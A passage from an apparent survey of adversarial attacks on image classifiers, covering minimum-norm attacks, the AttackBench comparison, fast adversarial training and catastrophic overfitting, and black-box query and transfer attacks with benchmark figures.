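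The attacker still has to search for c. Carlini and Wagner found that values below 0.1 rarely worked on MNIST, and values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. So they looked for the smallest successful c, trying 20 values per picture and running Adam for 10,000 steps for each value. The last 9,000 steps usually improved the result little, since Adam came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

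Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were much smaller than DeepFool's. On ImageNet, the average L2 length for an untargeted attack was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.17, compared with 0.85. Some perturbations were so small that rounding pixels to whole steps of 1/255 could undo them, so Carlini and Wagner rounded every result before counting it as a success.

Their separate L∞ attack had less of an advantage. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest wrong label as the target, it needed a larger average change than a repeated gradient-sign attack (0.0092 versus 0.0078). They described their L2 and L∞ attacks as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. No attack took more than a few minutes per picture, so the slowness matters little to an attacker altering one picture, but it matters to someone testing a defence on thousands.

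### Removing the search for the constant

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, measured how much the best constant varies. On MNIST, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value would do for every picture. Their attack, DDN, has no constant. It controls the length of the perturbation directly and uses the gradient only to choose a direction:

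1. Begin with the original picture and an allowed length ε of 1.
2. Compute the gradient, scale it to a fixed length α and add it to the perturbation.
3. If the current picture already fools the network, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it doesn't, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
4. Stretch or shrink the perturbation until its length is exactly ε, and clip invalid pixel values.
5. After a set number of rounds, return the shortest perturbation that fooled the network.

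Near the boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure. One increase and one decrease multiply the length ε by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, ε falls by 0.25% every two rounds, so the search becomes finer as it approaches the boundary. Scaling the gradient also avoids the problem with cross-entropy, whose gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack.

Rony's group attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures in under 10 minutes. The Carlini and Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and performed slightly worse when untargeted.

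DDN works only for the L2 norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to the L0, L1 and L∞ norms with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). According to *HO-FMN* (2024), ε starts at infinity, so the size of the perturbation isn't limited in the first steps, and the attack then alternates between two updates. One lowers ε for as long as the picture fools the network, and the other adjusts the perturbation to push the network towards an error while staying within the current ε. Unlike some earlier methods, the attack doesn't need to start from a picture that already fools the network.

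The L0 norm is the hardest for gradient methods because it counts changed pixels. Changing a pixel slightly more leaves the count the same, so the norm has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least, until the attack could not succeed with fewer pixels.

In *σ-zero* (2024), Cinà, Villani and colleagues instead use a smooth approximation of the number of changed values. For example, each value can contribute d²/(d² + σ), where d is the change to that value and σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.001 counts as about 0.001 and a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996. The sum over all values is therefore close to the true count but has a gradient. The attack also has a projection step that adjusts the balance between causing an error and changing few values as the search proceeds.

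### What it costs to attack 10,000 pictures

The table shows the number of forward and backward passes for 10,000 pictures, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The times assume 10,000 passes a second, a round number chosen for comparison.

| Attack | Steps per picture | Total passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 20 thousand | 2 seconds |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 2 million | 3 minutes |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 starts | 200 | 4 million | 7 minutes |
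| Carlini and Wagner, 20 constants, 10,000 steps each | 200,000 | 4 billion | 4.6 days |

The PGD figure is a maximum, because the attacker can stop attacking a picture once one run has succeeded. Nearly all pictures need only one run against an undefended network, but most need all ten against a robust one.

The PGD figure also covers only one budget, whereas DDN and the Carlini and Wagner attack estimate the smallest budget that works. Running PGD at ten budgets to get a similar estimate would bring the total to 40 million passes. The Carlini and Wagner attack still needs a hundred times as many passes, even with only one target label per picture.

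### AttackBench: comparing the attacks on equal terms

Most papers that introduced these attacks chose their own networks, settings and number of passes when comparing them with earlier ones. AttackBench tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. Cinà and colleagues ran them on the whole CIFAR-10 test set against five networks, and on 5,000 ImageNet pictures against four. One network in each group had no defence. The paper reports 815 experiments, although the runs it lists add up to 650.

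Each attack gets at most 2,000 passes per picture. The benchmark wraps the network in code that counts the passes. After the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, because some programs return only the last one they tried. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, Cinà's group searched over ten perturbation budgets and divided the 2,000 passes among them.

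To score an attack, they plotted robust accuracy against the budget. A stronger attack pushes this curve down sooner and leaves less area beneath it. They then built an ideal attack by taking, for each picture, the smallest perturbation that any tested attack had found. With ρ for the network's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ for the budget at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero, the score is

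> optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ · ε₀ − area under the ideal curve)

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10/255. The full rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9, measured in 255ths. If the ideal curve has an area of 3 and the attack's curve an area of 4, the attack's score is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83%. An attack's overall score is its average across the networks. A score of 100% would mean only that no other tested attack did better, since the true minimum is unknown.

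These were the two best attacks under each norm on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | Best | Second |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD for L1, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

PDPGD is another variant of gradient descent. Targeted APGD tries several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. On ImageNet, σ-zero, DDN and targeted APGD each again ranked first under its own norm, while APGD narrowly beat PDPGD under L1.

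Almost all of the top-ranked attacks scale or project the gradient, so its original size doesn't determine the step size. None uses a fixed step size, and only a few use momentum or Adam. These results support the design choices behind DDN and Auto-PGD.

The older attacks had mixed results. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method scored 94.6%, only three points below the winner, while FGSM scored 62.9% even with a search over budgets. DeepFool scored 46.8% in its Foolbox version, which stopped after about 130 forward passes. A version of the Carlini and Wagner attack scored 62.5% under the cap of 2,000 passes, but the published L2 settings would use 200 times as many. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it would be with days to run.

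Programming errors affected some of the scores. Cinà's group counted five and described three. The original code of an attack called BB crashes if any picture's starting point doesn't fool the network, TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes on certain class labels, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashes during projection. Inefficient code is harder to notice because the program still runs. Some versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step when one would be enough.

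The benchmark confirms some earlier claims of superiority and weakens others. σ-zero outperforms other L0 attacks by a large margin, as its paper claimed. Rony's group had claimed that DDN was comparable to the best L2 attacks overall and better than the Carlini and Wagner attack in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. In AttackBench, DDN tied for first on CIFAR-10 and came first on ImageNet. Pintor's group reported that FMN significantly outperformed existing L∞ attacks, but in AttackBench it came third on ImageNet and missed the top five on CIFAR-10, behind APGD and the basic iterative method from 2016.

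Implementations of the same attack often differed more than the leading attacks differed from one another. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, for instance, APGD scored 97.5% in its original code and 77.5% in another library. A new attack can therefore appear to beat an old one because it was compared with a poor implementation of the old one.

AttackBench isn't fully independent either. Developers of σ-zero, DDN and FMN helped create it, and two of its creators wrote AdvLib, a library whose versions of attacks often rank near the top. Splitting the passes among ten budgets also puts fixed-budget attacks at a disadvantage. But the code is public, and APGD, which none of its creators developed, still matched or beat their attacks under L2 and L∞ on CIFAR-10.

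No attack scored 100% under any norm, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that another attack found. Cinà and colleagues therefore suggest combining attacks to test a network. AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, does this.

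## Using fast attacks to train more robust models

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples that an attack generates during training. The attack runs on every batch of pictures, so its speed largely determines how long training takes. All perturbation budgets in this section are under the L∞ norm, and PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps.

### A maximisation inside a minimisation

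Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's parameters, it is

> min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the pictures that the attack produces. Each batch takes two stages:

1. Hold θ fixed and run K steps of PGD on the pictures.
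2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed pictures, and update θ.

The second stage treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but when Mądry's group trained them, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

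The parameter update takes as many passes as one attack step, so adversarial training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's group used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps, which should make training about 8 times as long. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 5,418 minutes for this training and 780 for ordinary training, a factor of about 7. The trained network was also less accurate on unperturbed pictures, scoring 87.3% instead of about 95%.

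Training with FGSM uses K = 1 and takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training. But Mądry's group found that at large perturbation budgets it gave no robustness against PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to handle only those. At small budgets, where the loss is often almost linear, FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

### "Free" training: two gradients from one backward pass

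Backpropagation can compute the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the picture in the same backward pass, because the two calculations share most of their steps. Shafahi and colleagues used the first gradient to update the network and the second to update the perturbation:

> δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g))

One pass through the network gives only one attack step, so they trained on each batch m times in a row and divided the number of epochs (passes through the training data) by m. With m = 8, 200 epochs become 25, and the total number of parameter updates stays the same. The perturbation improves over the eight repeats, although each step uses a gradient from the network as it was before the latest update.

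This table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Minutes | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy, PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Free, m = 2 | 816 | 91.5% | 33.9% |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Free training with m = 8 matched the robustness of PGD training in about the time of ordinary training. A rival method, YOPO, avoids many full backward passes by reusing the gradient at the output of the first layer while it updates the perturbation, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. In a direct comparison on a larger network, free training by Shafahi's group reached 48.03% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, against 47.98% for YOPO.

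The reduction in computation mattered most on ImageNet, where two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training. Shafahi's group used four for about two days.

### "Fast" training: one step from a random start

Free training uses FGSM steps, yet the models it produces resist PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) asked why it succeeds where ordinary FGSM training fails. Free training starts each new batch from the previous batch's perturbation, a choice that *SORA* (2026) connects to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many pictures. Wong and colleagues doubted that the old perturbation was a useful starting point and suspected that any nonzero start would work.

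They therefore changed each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, took one FGSM step and clipped the total change to the same range. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts and ε = 8/255.

| Starting perturbation in training | Step size | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| From the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.0% |
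| Random | 10/255 | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.0% |

The distribution of the random start also affects robustness. R+FGSM uses random moves that all have the same size. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, training with it gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Training with a uniform random start and a full-sized step gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

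An epoch of this "fast" training takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs, because the attack and the parameter update need separate backward passes. Wong's group made up for this with two standard techniques. A cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls during training, reduced the number of epochs needed, and lower-precision arithmetic made each epoch faster. Their network reached 45% accuracy against PGD at 8/255 after about 6 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

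The original PGD training took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, but most of the difference comes from changes other than the faster attack. With the same two techniques and the group's own network, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. Replacing PGD with a single-step attack therefore made training less than three times faster.

The paper's claim that fast training is as effective as PGD training is also too strong for CIFAR-10. PGD training with the new techniques reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% in 12 minutes for fast training.

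On ImageNet, fast training took 12.1 hours on four graphics processors, while free training took 52.2 hours. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, accuracy under PGD with ten restarts was 43.4% for fast training and 43.3% for free training. At 4/255, free training was slightly better, with 31.1% against 30.2%.

Wong's group showed that fast training made small MNIST networks robust, rather than only making PGD fail. They used an exact verification method, which proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. At a budget of 0.1, they verified 96.8% of test pictures for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Exact verification is too slow for larger networks.

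### Catastrophic overfitting

The two scores of 0% in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network at first becomes robust, then suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack used in training. In ordinary robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy declines gradually, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

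*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the collapse in a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out pictures fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. When Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive saves, while accuracy on unperturbed pictures rose from 73% to 80%.

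The simplest remedy is to stop training when the collapse begins. After each epoch, Wong's group ran five-step PGD on one batch of training pictures and stopped if accuracy dropped suddenly. This raised the final score from 0% to 38.9% for the zero start and to 40.4% for the oversized step, again at 8/255. The attack used for this check must be strong enough to reveal the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against a three-step attack was still 86% after the collapse.

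### Explanations and remedies

Wong's group blamed the collapse on a lack of variety in the training examples. When FGSM starts from zero perturbation, it changes nearly every value by exactly ε, so the network can learn to classify correctly at that distance but wrongly at smaller ones, as in the curved-loss example in the section on FGSM. The group supported this explanation by showing that PGD perturbations contained more intermediate values against collapsed networks than against networks that had not collapsed. N-FGSM builds on the explanation by drawing the random start from a range wider than the budget and adjusting the step size to match.

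Another explanation concerns the gradient. In Pan's runs, the FGSM and PGD directions grew less alike over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. GradAlign, an earlier method, tries to prevent this by penalising the network when gradients at neighbouring points point in different directions. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related warning sign. A few training pictures become "abnormal", meaning that the attack step lowers their loss instead of raising it, and the paper proposes penalising changes in these examples. It reports that this eliminates the collapse, but one version of the method averaged only 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which suggests that some runs still collapsed.

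Other researchers looked at what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern called a trigger. Here the trigger would be the one-step perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* instead reports that the collapsed network has almost completely forgotten features shared by several classes. This forgetting could be either a cause or a result of the collapse.

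Pan attributes the collapse to the parameters drifting in a direction that barely affects the training loss. He compared the network's current parameters with their running average over recent training. Moving from the average to the collapsed parameters changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the drift. His remedy resets the parameters to their average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 drops more than 8 points below its best value.

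Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed pictures. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The evidence is limited because the reset was triggered in only one of the four runs, and Pan calculates that the results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The reset also does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where he measured the drift, because the average eventually drifts too.

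These explanations can all be partly right. For example, low variety in the perturbations could allow the gradient to become misleading, while the flat training loss would explain why the network doesn't recover. Several different remedies work on CIFAR-10, so the success of any one of them doesn't establish the cause.

### How the cheap methods compare now

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with more than 20 methods under the same conditions. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack and averaged it over three runs.

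| Training method | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 32 |
| Free | 44.3% | 33 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 |

LIET removes information about the label during training, and NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs. Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark selects the network from the epoch that did best under PGD-10, which amounts to early stopping.

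The best one-step methods come within half a point of the best PGD result in less than half the training time. Pan's method later reached 50.45% in 63 minutes. Comparing one-step methods with PGD training without weight averaging would make them look better than they are, because averaging adds six points to PGD with almost no extra computation.

Success on CIFAR-10 doesn't always carry over to harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet at 8/255, NuAT fell to 10.2%, while LIET scored 19.9% and PGD with weight averaging 19.8%. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

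### The highest robust accuracies

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. In late 2020, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0%, the fast-trained network of Wong and colleagues 43.2% and the leader 65.9%. In April 2026, the leader scored 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on unperturbed pictures.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues introduced that network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They combined tests on people with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from quantities such as network size and amount of data. A later method, MeanSparse, added an operation to the same network and scored 75.3% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation reduced the score to 73.1%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second.

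Faster attacks explain little of the rise from 44% to 73.7%. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) traces the progress up to 61.1% and attributes parts of it to early stopping, data augmentation and better network design. The current leader also trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in the original CIFAR-10 training set. Pan and Yao warn that so much synthetic data can weaken the separation between training and test images and make robustness look higher than it is. They therefore ban extra data from their benchmark, so its scores, about 50%, are a better measure of what the training methods achieve by themselves.

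## Attacking models whose gradients are unavailable

Every attack described so far needs a backward pass through the target model. An attacker who can't run one can query the model for its scores or only its label, or can make the adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope it also fools the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that papers often compare attacks that assume very different knowledge of the target, which makes the published query counts hard to interpret.

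### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

If a service returns scores, the attacker can compute the loss F for any picture they send. To estimate how the loss responds to pixel value i, they raise that value by a small amount h, lower it by h, and compare the results:

> gᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. The two queries give information only about value i, so a picture with n values needs 2n queries for one gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates this for Inception v3, which takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. One gradient therefore takes 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, that is about three hours, and a targeted attack can require hundreds of gradients.

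ZOO, named after zeroth-order optimisation (which uses only a function's values), estimates the slopes for a small batch of pixel values, changes those values immediately and moves on to another batch, so it never computes the whole gradient. Chen and colleagues also start with the pixels that seem to matter most, and search for a low-resolution perturbation (a 32 × 32 colour one has only 3,072 values) that they enlarge to fit the picture.

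ZOO uses the Carlini and Wagner objective, which compares logits. An attacker can still make this comparison when a service returns only probabilities, because the difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Rounding is a bigger problem, because a small step h may not change the rounded scores.

### Estimating the gradient from random directions

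Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixel values at once. (Ilyas and Engstrom later worked on the study of non-robust features described earlier.) Their attack draws n random pictures u₁ to uₙ, with every entry taken from a normal distribution, and computes

> g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

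where σ sets the size of the change. If the loss is nearly linear over that distance, the bracket is proportional to how well uᵢ lines up with the true gradient. Directions that agree with the gradient get a positive weight, and directions that oppose it get a negative one. In the average, the parts that point along the gradient add up and the rest mostly cancels. The attack still takes 2n queries, but n is now the number of directions, which the attacker chooses, instead of the number of pixel values.

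The estimate is poor when n is small. With 50 directions on an Inception v3 picture, a step along the estimate raises a linear loss only about 1.4% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the estimate takes 100 queries instead of 536,406, so the attacker makes about 73 times as much progress per query.

The attack passes the sign of the estimated gradient to PGD. More accurate estimates require more queries, so under a fixed query limit the attacker must balance the accuracy of each estimate against the number of steps. On 1,000 ImageNet images with random target labels and an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues report that this is two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier methods based on gradient estimation, such as ZOO, needed.

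### Square Attack: random search

Square Attack, introduced by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues in 2020, uses scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. Its L∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes, each of which moves a colour channel up or down by the full budget ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position and reset the perturbation inside it, moving each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
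3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the loss has improved, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that gradually get smaller, until the label changes or the queries run out.

Square Attack tests each proposed change with one query. It keeps nearly every value of the perturbation at the edge of its allowed range, where the best perturbation lies when the loss is linear. The changes are square blocks, which suit convolutional networks because these process neighbouring pixels together. Because each proposal is a guess, most queries bring no progress once the easy improvements are gone, and the search can get stuck where no single square helps. AutoAttack includes Square Attack because bad gradients can't affect it.

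In *BlackboxBench* (2023), Zheng, Yan and colleagues tested 59 black-box attacks published between 2017 and 2023, and ranked Square Attack first among the score-based random searches. When they raised the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 32/255, its success rate rose from 31% to 100%. The random-direction attack from Ilyas's group reached only 79% at the larger budget, the lowest of the score-based attacks. The original paper reported 99.2% for this attack but allowed up to a million queries per picture, while Zheng and colleagues stopped untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries and targeted ones after 100,000.

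Search without gradients is especially useful under the L0 norm, which has no useful gradient. In *one-pixel attacks*, the attacker looks for a single pixel that can be recoloured to change the label. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that most such attacks use differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate pixels and combines the better ones into new candidates.

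### Attacks that see only the label

Many services don't return a full list of scores. The Google Cloud Vision service that Ilyas's group attacked in 2018 gave at most ten labels per picture, with confidence scores that didn't add up to 1. The group therefore started from a picture that already had the target label and gradually blended in the original picture, keeping the target label among the results. When the group could see only the top label and its score, the method worked on 93.6% of ImageNet pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. The group also used it for what they describe as the first targeted attack on the Google service.

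If the service returns only a label, small changes to the picture usually don't affect the output. Ilyas's group added random noise to the picture many times and counted how often the target label appeared. They used the count as a substitute score, but each score took many queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

Boundary Attack, published by Wieland Brendel and colleagues in 2018, doesn't need a substitute score. It starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong, which can be a different photograph or random noise, and moves towards the original:

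1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original about the same.
2. Take a small step towards the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the new picture if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.
4. Adjust the step sizes according to how often the steps succeed, and repeat.

The picture moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels while getting closer to the original. It is adversarial at every stage, so the attacker can stop at any time. But each query reveals only whether one random step was acceptable, so progress is slow.

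HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, estimates which way the boundary faces. To do this, it uses binary search to find a point very close to the boundary. Suppose the original picture and a wrongly labelled one are 64 apart in L2 distance. The attacker queries the picture halfway between them, which replaces the wrongly labelled end if the model mislabels it and the correctly labelled end otherwise. The distance between the ends is now 32, and after ten queries it is 0.0625. If the line between the two starting pictures crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the closest to the original.

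The rest of the attack repeats these steps:

1. From the boundary point, make many small random moves and query the label after each.
2. Add up the moves that gave a wrong label and subtract those that gave the right one. The result points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
3. Step in that direction, shortening the step if the label is no longer wrong.
4. Run a binary search between the new point and the original to return to the boundary.

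The random moves are informative only near the boundary, where some of them change the label. Further away, the model would return the same label for all of them.

A two-dimensional example shows why stepping away from the boundary brings the attacker closer to the original. The original is at (0, 0), and the model is wrong everywhere above the line y = 1. From the boundary point (2, 1), at a distance of 2.24, the attacker steps up to (2, 2). The straight line back to the original crosses the boundary at (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. Another round leads to (0.5, 1), at a distance of 1.12, and the smallest possible distance is 1. Real boundaries curve, and a bad estimate of which direction to step wastes the queries used to make it.

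Suya and colleagues conclude that label-only attacks that estimate gradients are better at minimising the perturbation, while those that don't tend to do better within a fixed budget, especially under L∞. In BlackboxBench, random searches also outperformed most gradient-estimating methods in untargeted L∞ attacks, but the best label-only attack overall was CISA, which uses a surrogate model to help estimate gradients.

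Researchers have neglected the common case in which a service returns only the top few scores. Suya's group found just one attack designed for it, by Ilyas's group, so they adapted Square Attack to it. In targeted attacks with access to the top score alone, their version clearly beat the older attack. Yet SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, mostly did better than both. Having the score as well as the label should help an attacker, so the top score is probably more useful than current results suggest.

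### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker with a good surrogate may not need to query the target at all. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed how to build one, which they called a substitute, from the target's own labels:

1. Collect a small set of pictures of the kind the target classifies, and query the target for their labels.
2. Train a surrogate on the labelled pictures.
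3. Make a new picture from each old one by taking a small step in the direction that most changes the surrogate's score for its label.
4. Query the target for the new labels, add the new pictures to the set and retrain.
5. After a few rounds, run a white-box attack on the surrogate and use the results against the target.

The third step concentrates the queries on the inputs most useful for training the surrogate to match the target's boundaries. The set of pictures doubles each round, growing from 100 to 3,200 after five rounds. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can make any number of adversarial examples without further queries.

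According to Suya's group, surrogates built this way fail for complex image classification. Copying a model without any of its training data takes many queries. DisGUIDE, one such method, needs at least four million to copy a CIFAR-10 model.

Most current transfer attacks therefore use a pretrained public model as the surrogate. In experiments, the surrogate and the target usually share the same training data, such as ImageNet. A company's private model may have different training data and labels, and Suya's group cite evidence that attacks can succeed far less often when the training data do not overlap. Results on public ImageNet models may therefore overstate the danger to private ones, although researchers have also transferred attacks to commercial cars, as a later section describes.

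### Making adversarial examples transfer better

The extra steps of an iterative attack can exploit details of the surrogate that other models don't share. Zheng and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the surrogate. Most remedies resemble methods used to prevent overfitting during training.

One remedy is momentum. Instead of following each new gradient g, the attack keeps a running total m:

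> m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁
>
> x ← clip(x + α · sign(m))

The constant μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and dividing each new gradient by its L1 norm stops a single large one from dominating. The sum grows in directions that persist from step to step, while changes in other directions cancel out.

The input diversity method randomly resizes and pads the picture, with a set probability, before computing a gradient. This favours perturbations that work more generally over those that work only at one exact size and position. SIA, a later method, applies several transformations to the same picture and was the best untargeted transfer attack in BlackboxBench.

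An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once, for example by computing the perturbation against the average of their logits. A perturbation that fools several different networks is more likely to fool another. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through every surrogate.

These methods can be combined. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of transfer attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.03. The best pair, SIA with an ensemble of five surrogates, had an average success rate of 78.5% across 17 ImageNet models. But those 17 include the five surrogates, so part of the average comes from white-box attacks. If the attack succeeded on every image for the five surrogates, its average on the other 12 models would be about 70%.

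Targeted transfer is much harder, because the other model has to make one particular mistake. The most successful approach in BlackboxBench fine-tunes the surrogate and attacks many slightly different versions of it.

The choice of surrogate also matters. Zheng and colleagues found that similar training made more difference to transfer than similar network design. Attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, and Swin, a family of transformers (networks that compare distant parts of a picture directly). They transferred very poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained models, and better between models with the same kind of training. The group links this to ordinary and adversarially trained networks responding to different spatial frequencies (mixtures of coarse and fine detail), so that a perturbation made for one kind contains little that affects the other.

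Deciding when to stop is harder in a transfer attack than in a white-box attack. Suya's group found that their attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. The success rate of a targeted attack with momentum and input diversity rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. But against an adversarially trained model, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the surrogates' loss kept rising. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that untargeted momentum attacks did best with ten steps and got worse with more, because the running total of gradients grew too large. Smaller steps or occasional resets largely solved this. The best number of steps therefore depends on the target model and the attacker's goal, and can't be determined from the surrogate's loss.

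### Using a surrogate to save queries

The simplest way to combine a surrogate with query access is to try a transferred example first and start a query attack only if that example fails. Suya's group did this with four surrogates and Square Attack, and called the result Hybrid-Square. It needed 117 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack alone.

ODS-RGF uses surrogates to choose better directions for gradient estimation. The paper that introduced it reported that it beat Square Attack, which had no surrogates to work with. When that comparison was checked with surrogates available to both methods, Square Attack was far ahead. BlackboxBench also supports the view that surrogates help. Its best score-based attacks, MCG and PRGF, both use them, as does CISA.

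The table shows how much the counts depend on what the attacker knows.

| Attack | Information used | Model, data and budget | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | All scores | Inception v3, ImageNet, targeted, L∞ 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| Blending from the target class | Top label and score | Same | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
| Blending with noise | Top label | Same, but only 100 pictures | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
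| Square Attack | All scores | Set-up of the ODS-RGF paper | 100% | 2,317 (mean) |
| ODS-RGF | All scores, four surrogates | Same as Square Attack | 97.7% | 1,242 (mean) |
| Hybrid-Square | All scores, four surrogates | Same as Square Attack | 100% | 117 (mean) |
| SIA with ensemble | Five surrogates | 17 ImageNet models, untargeted, L∞ 0.03 | 78.5% | 0 |

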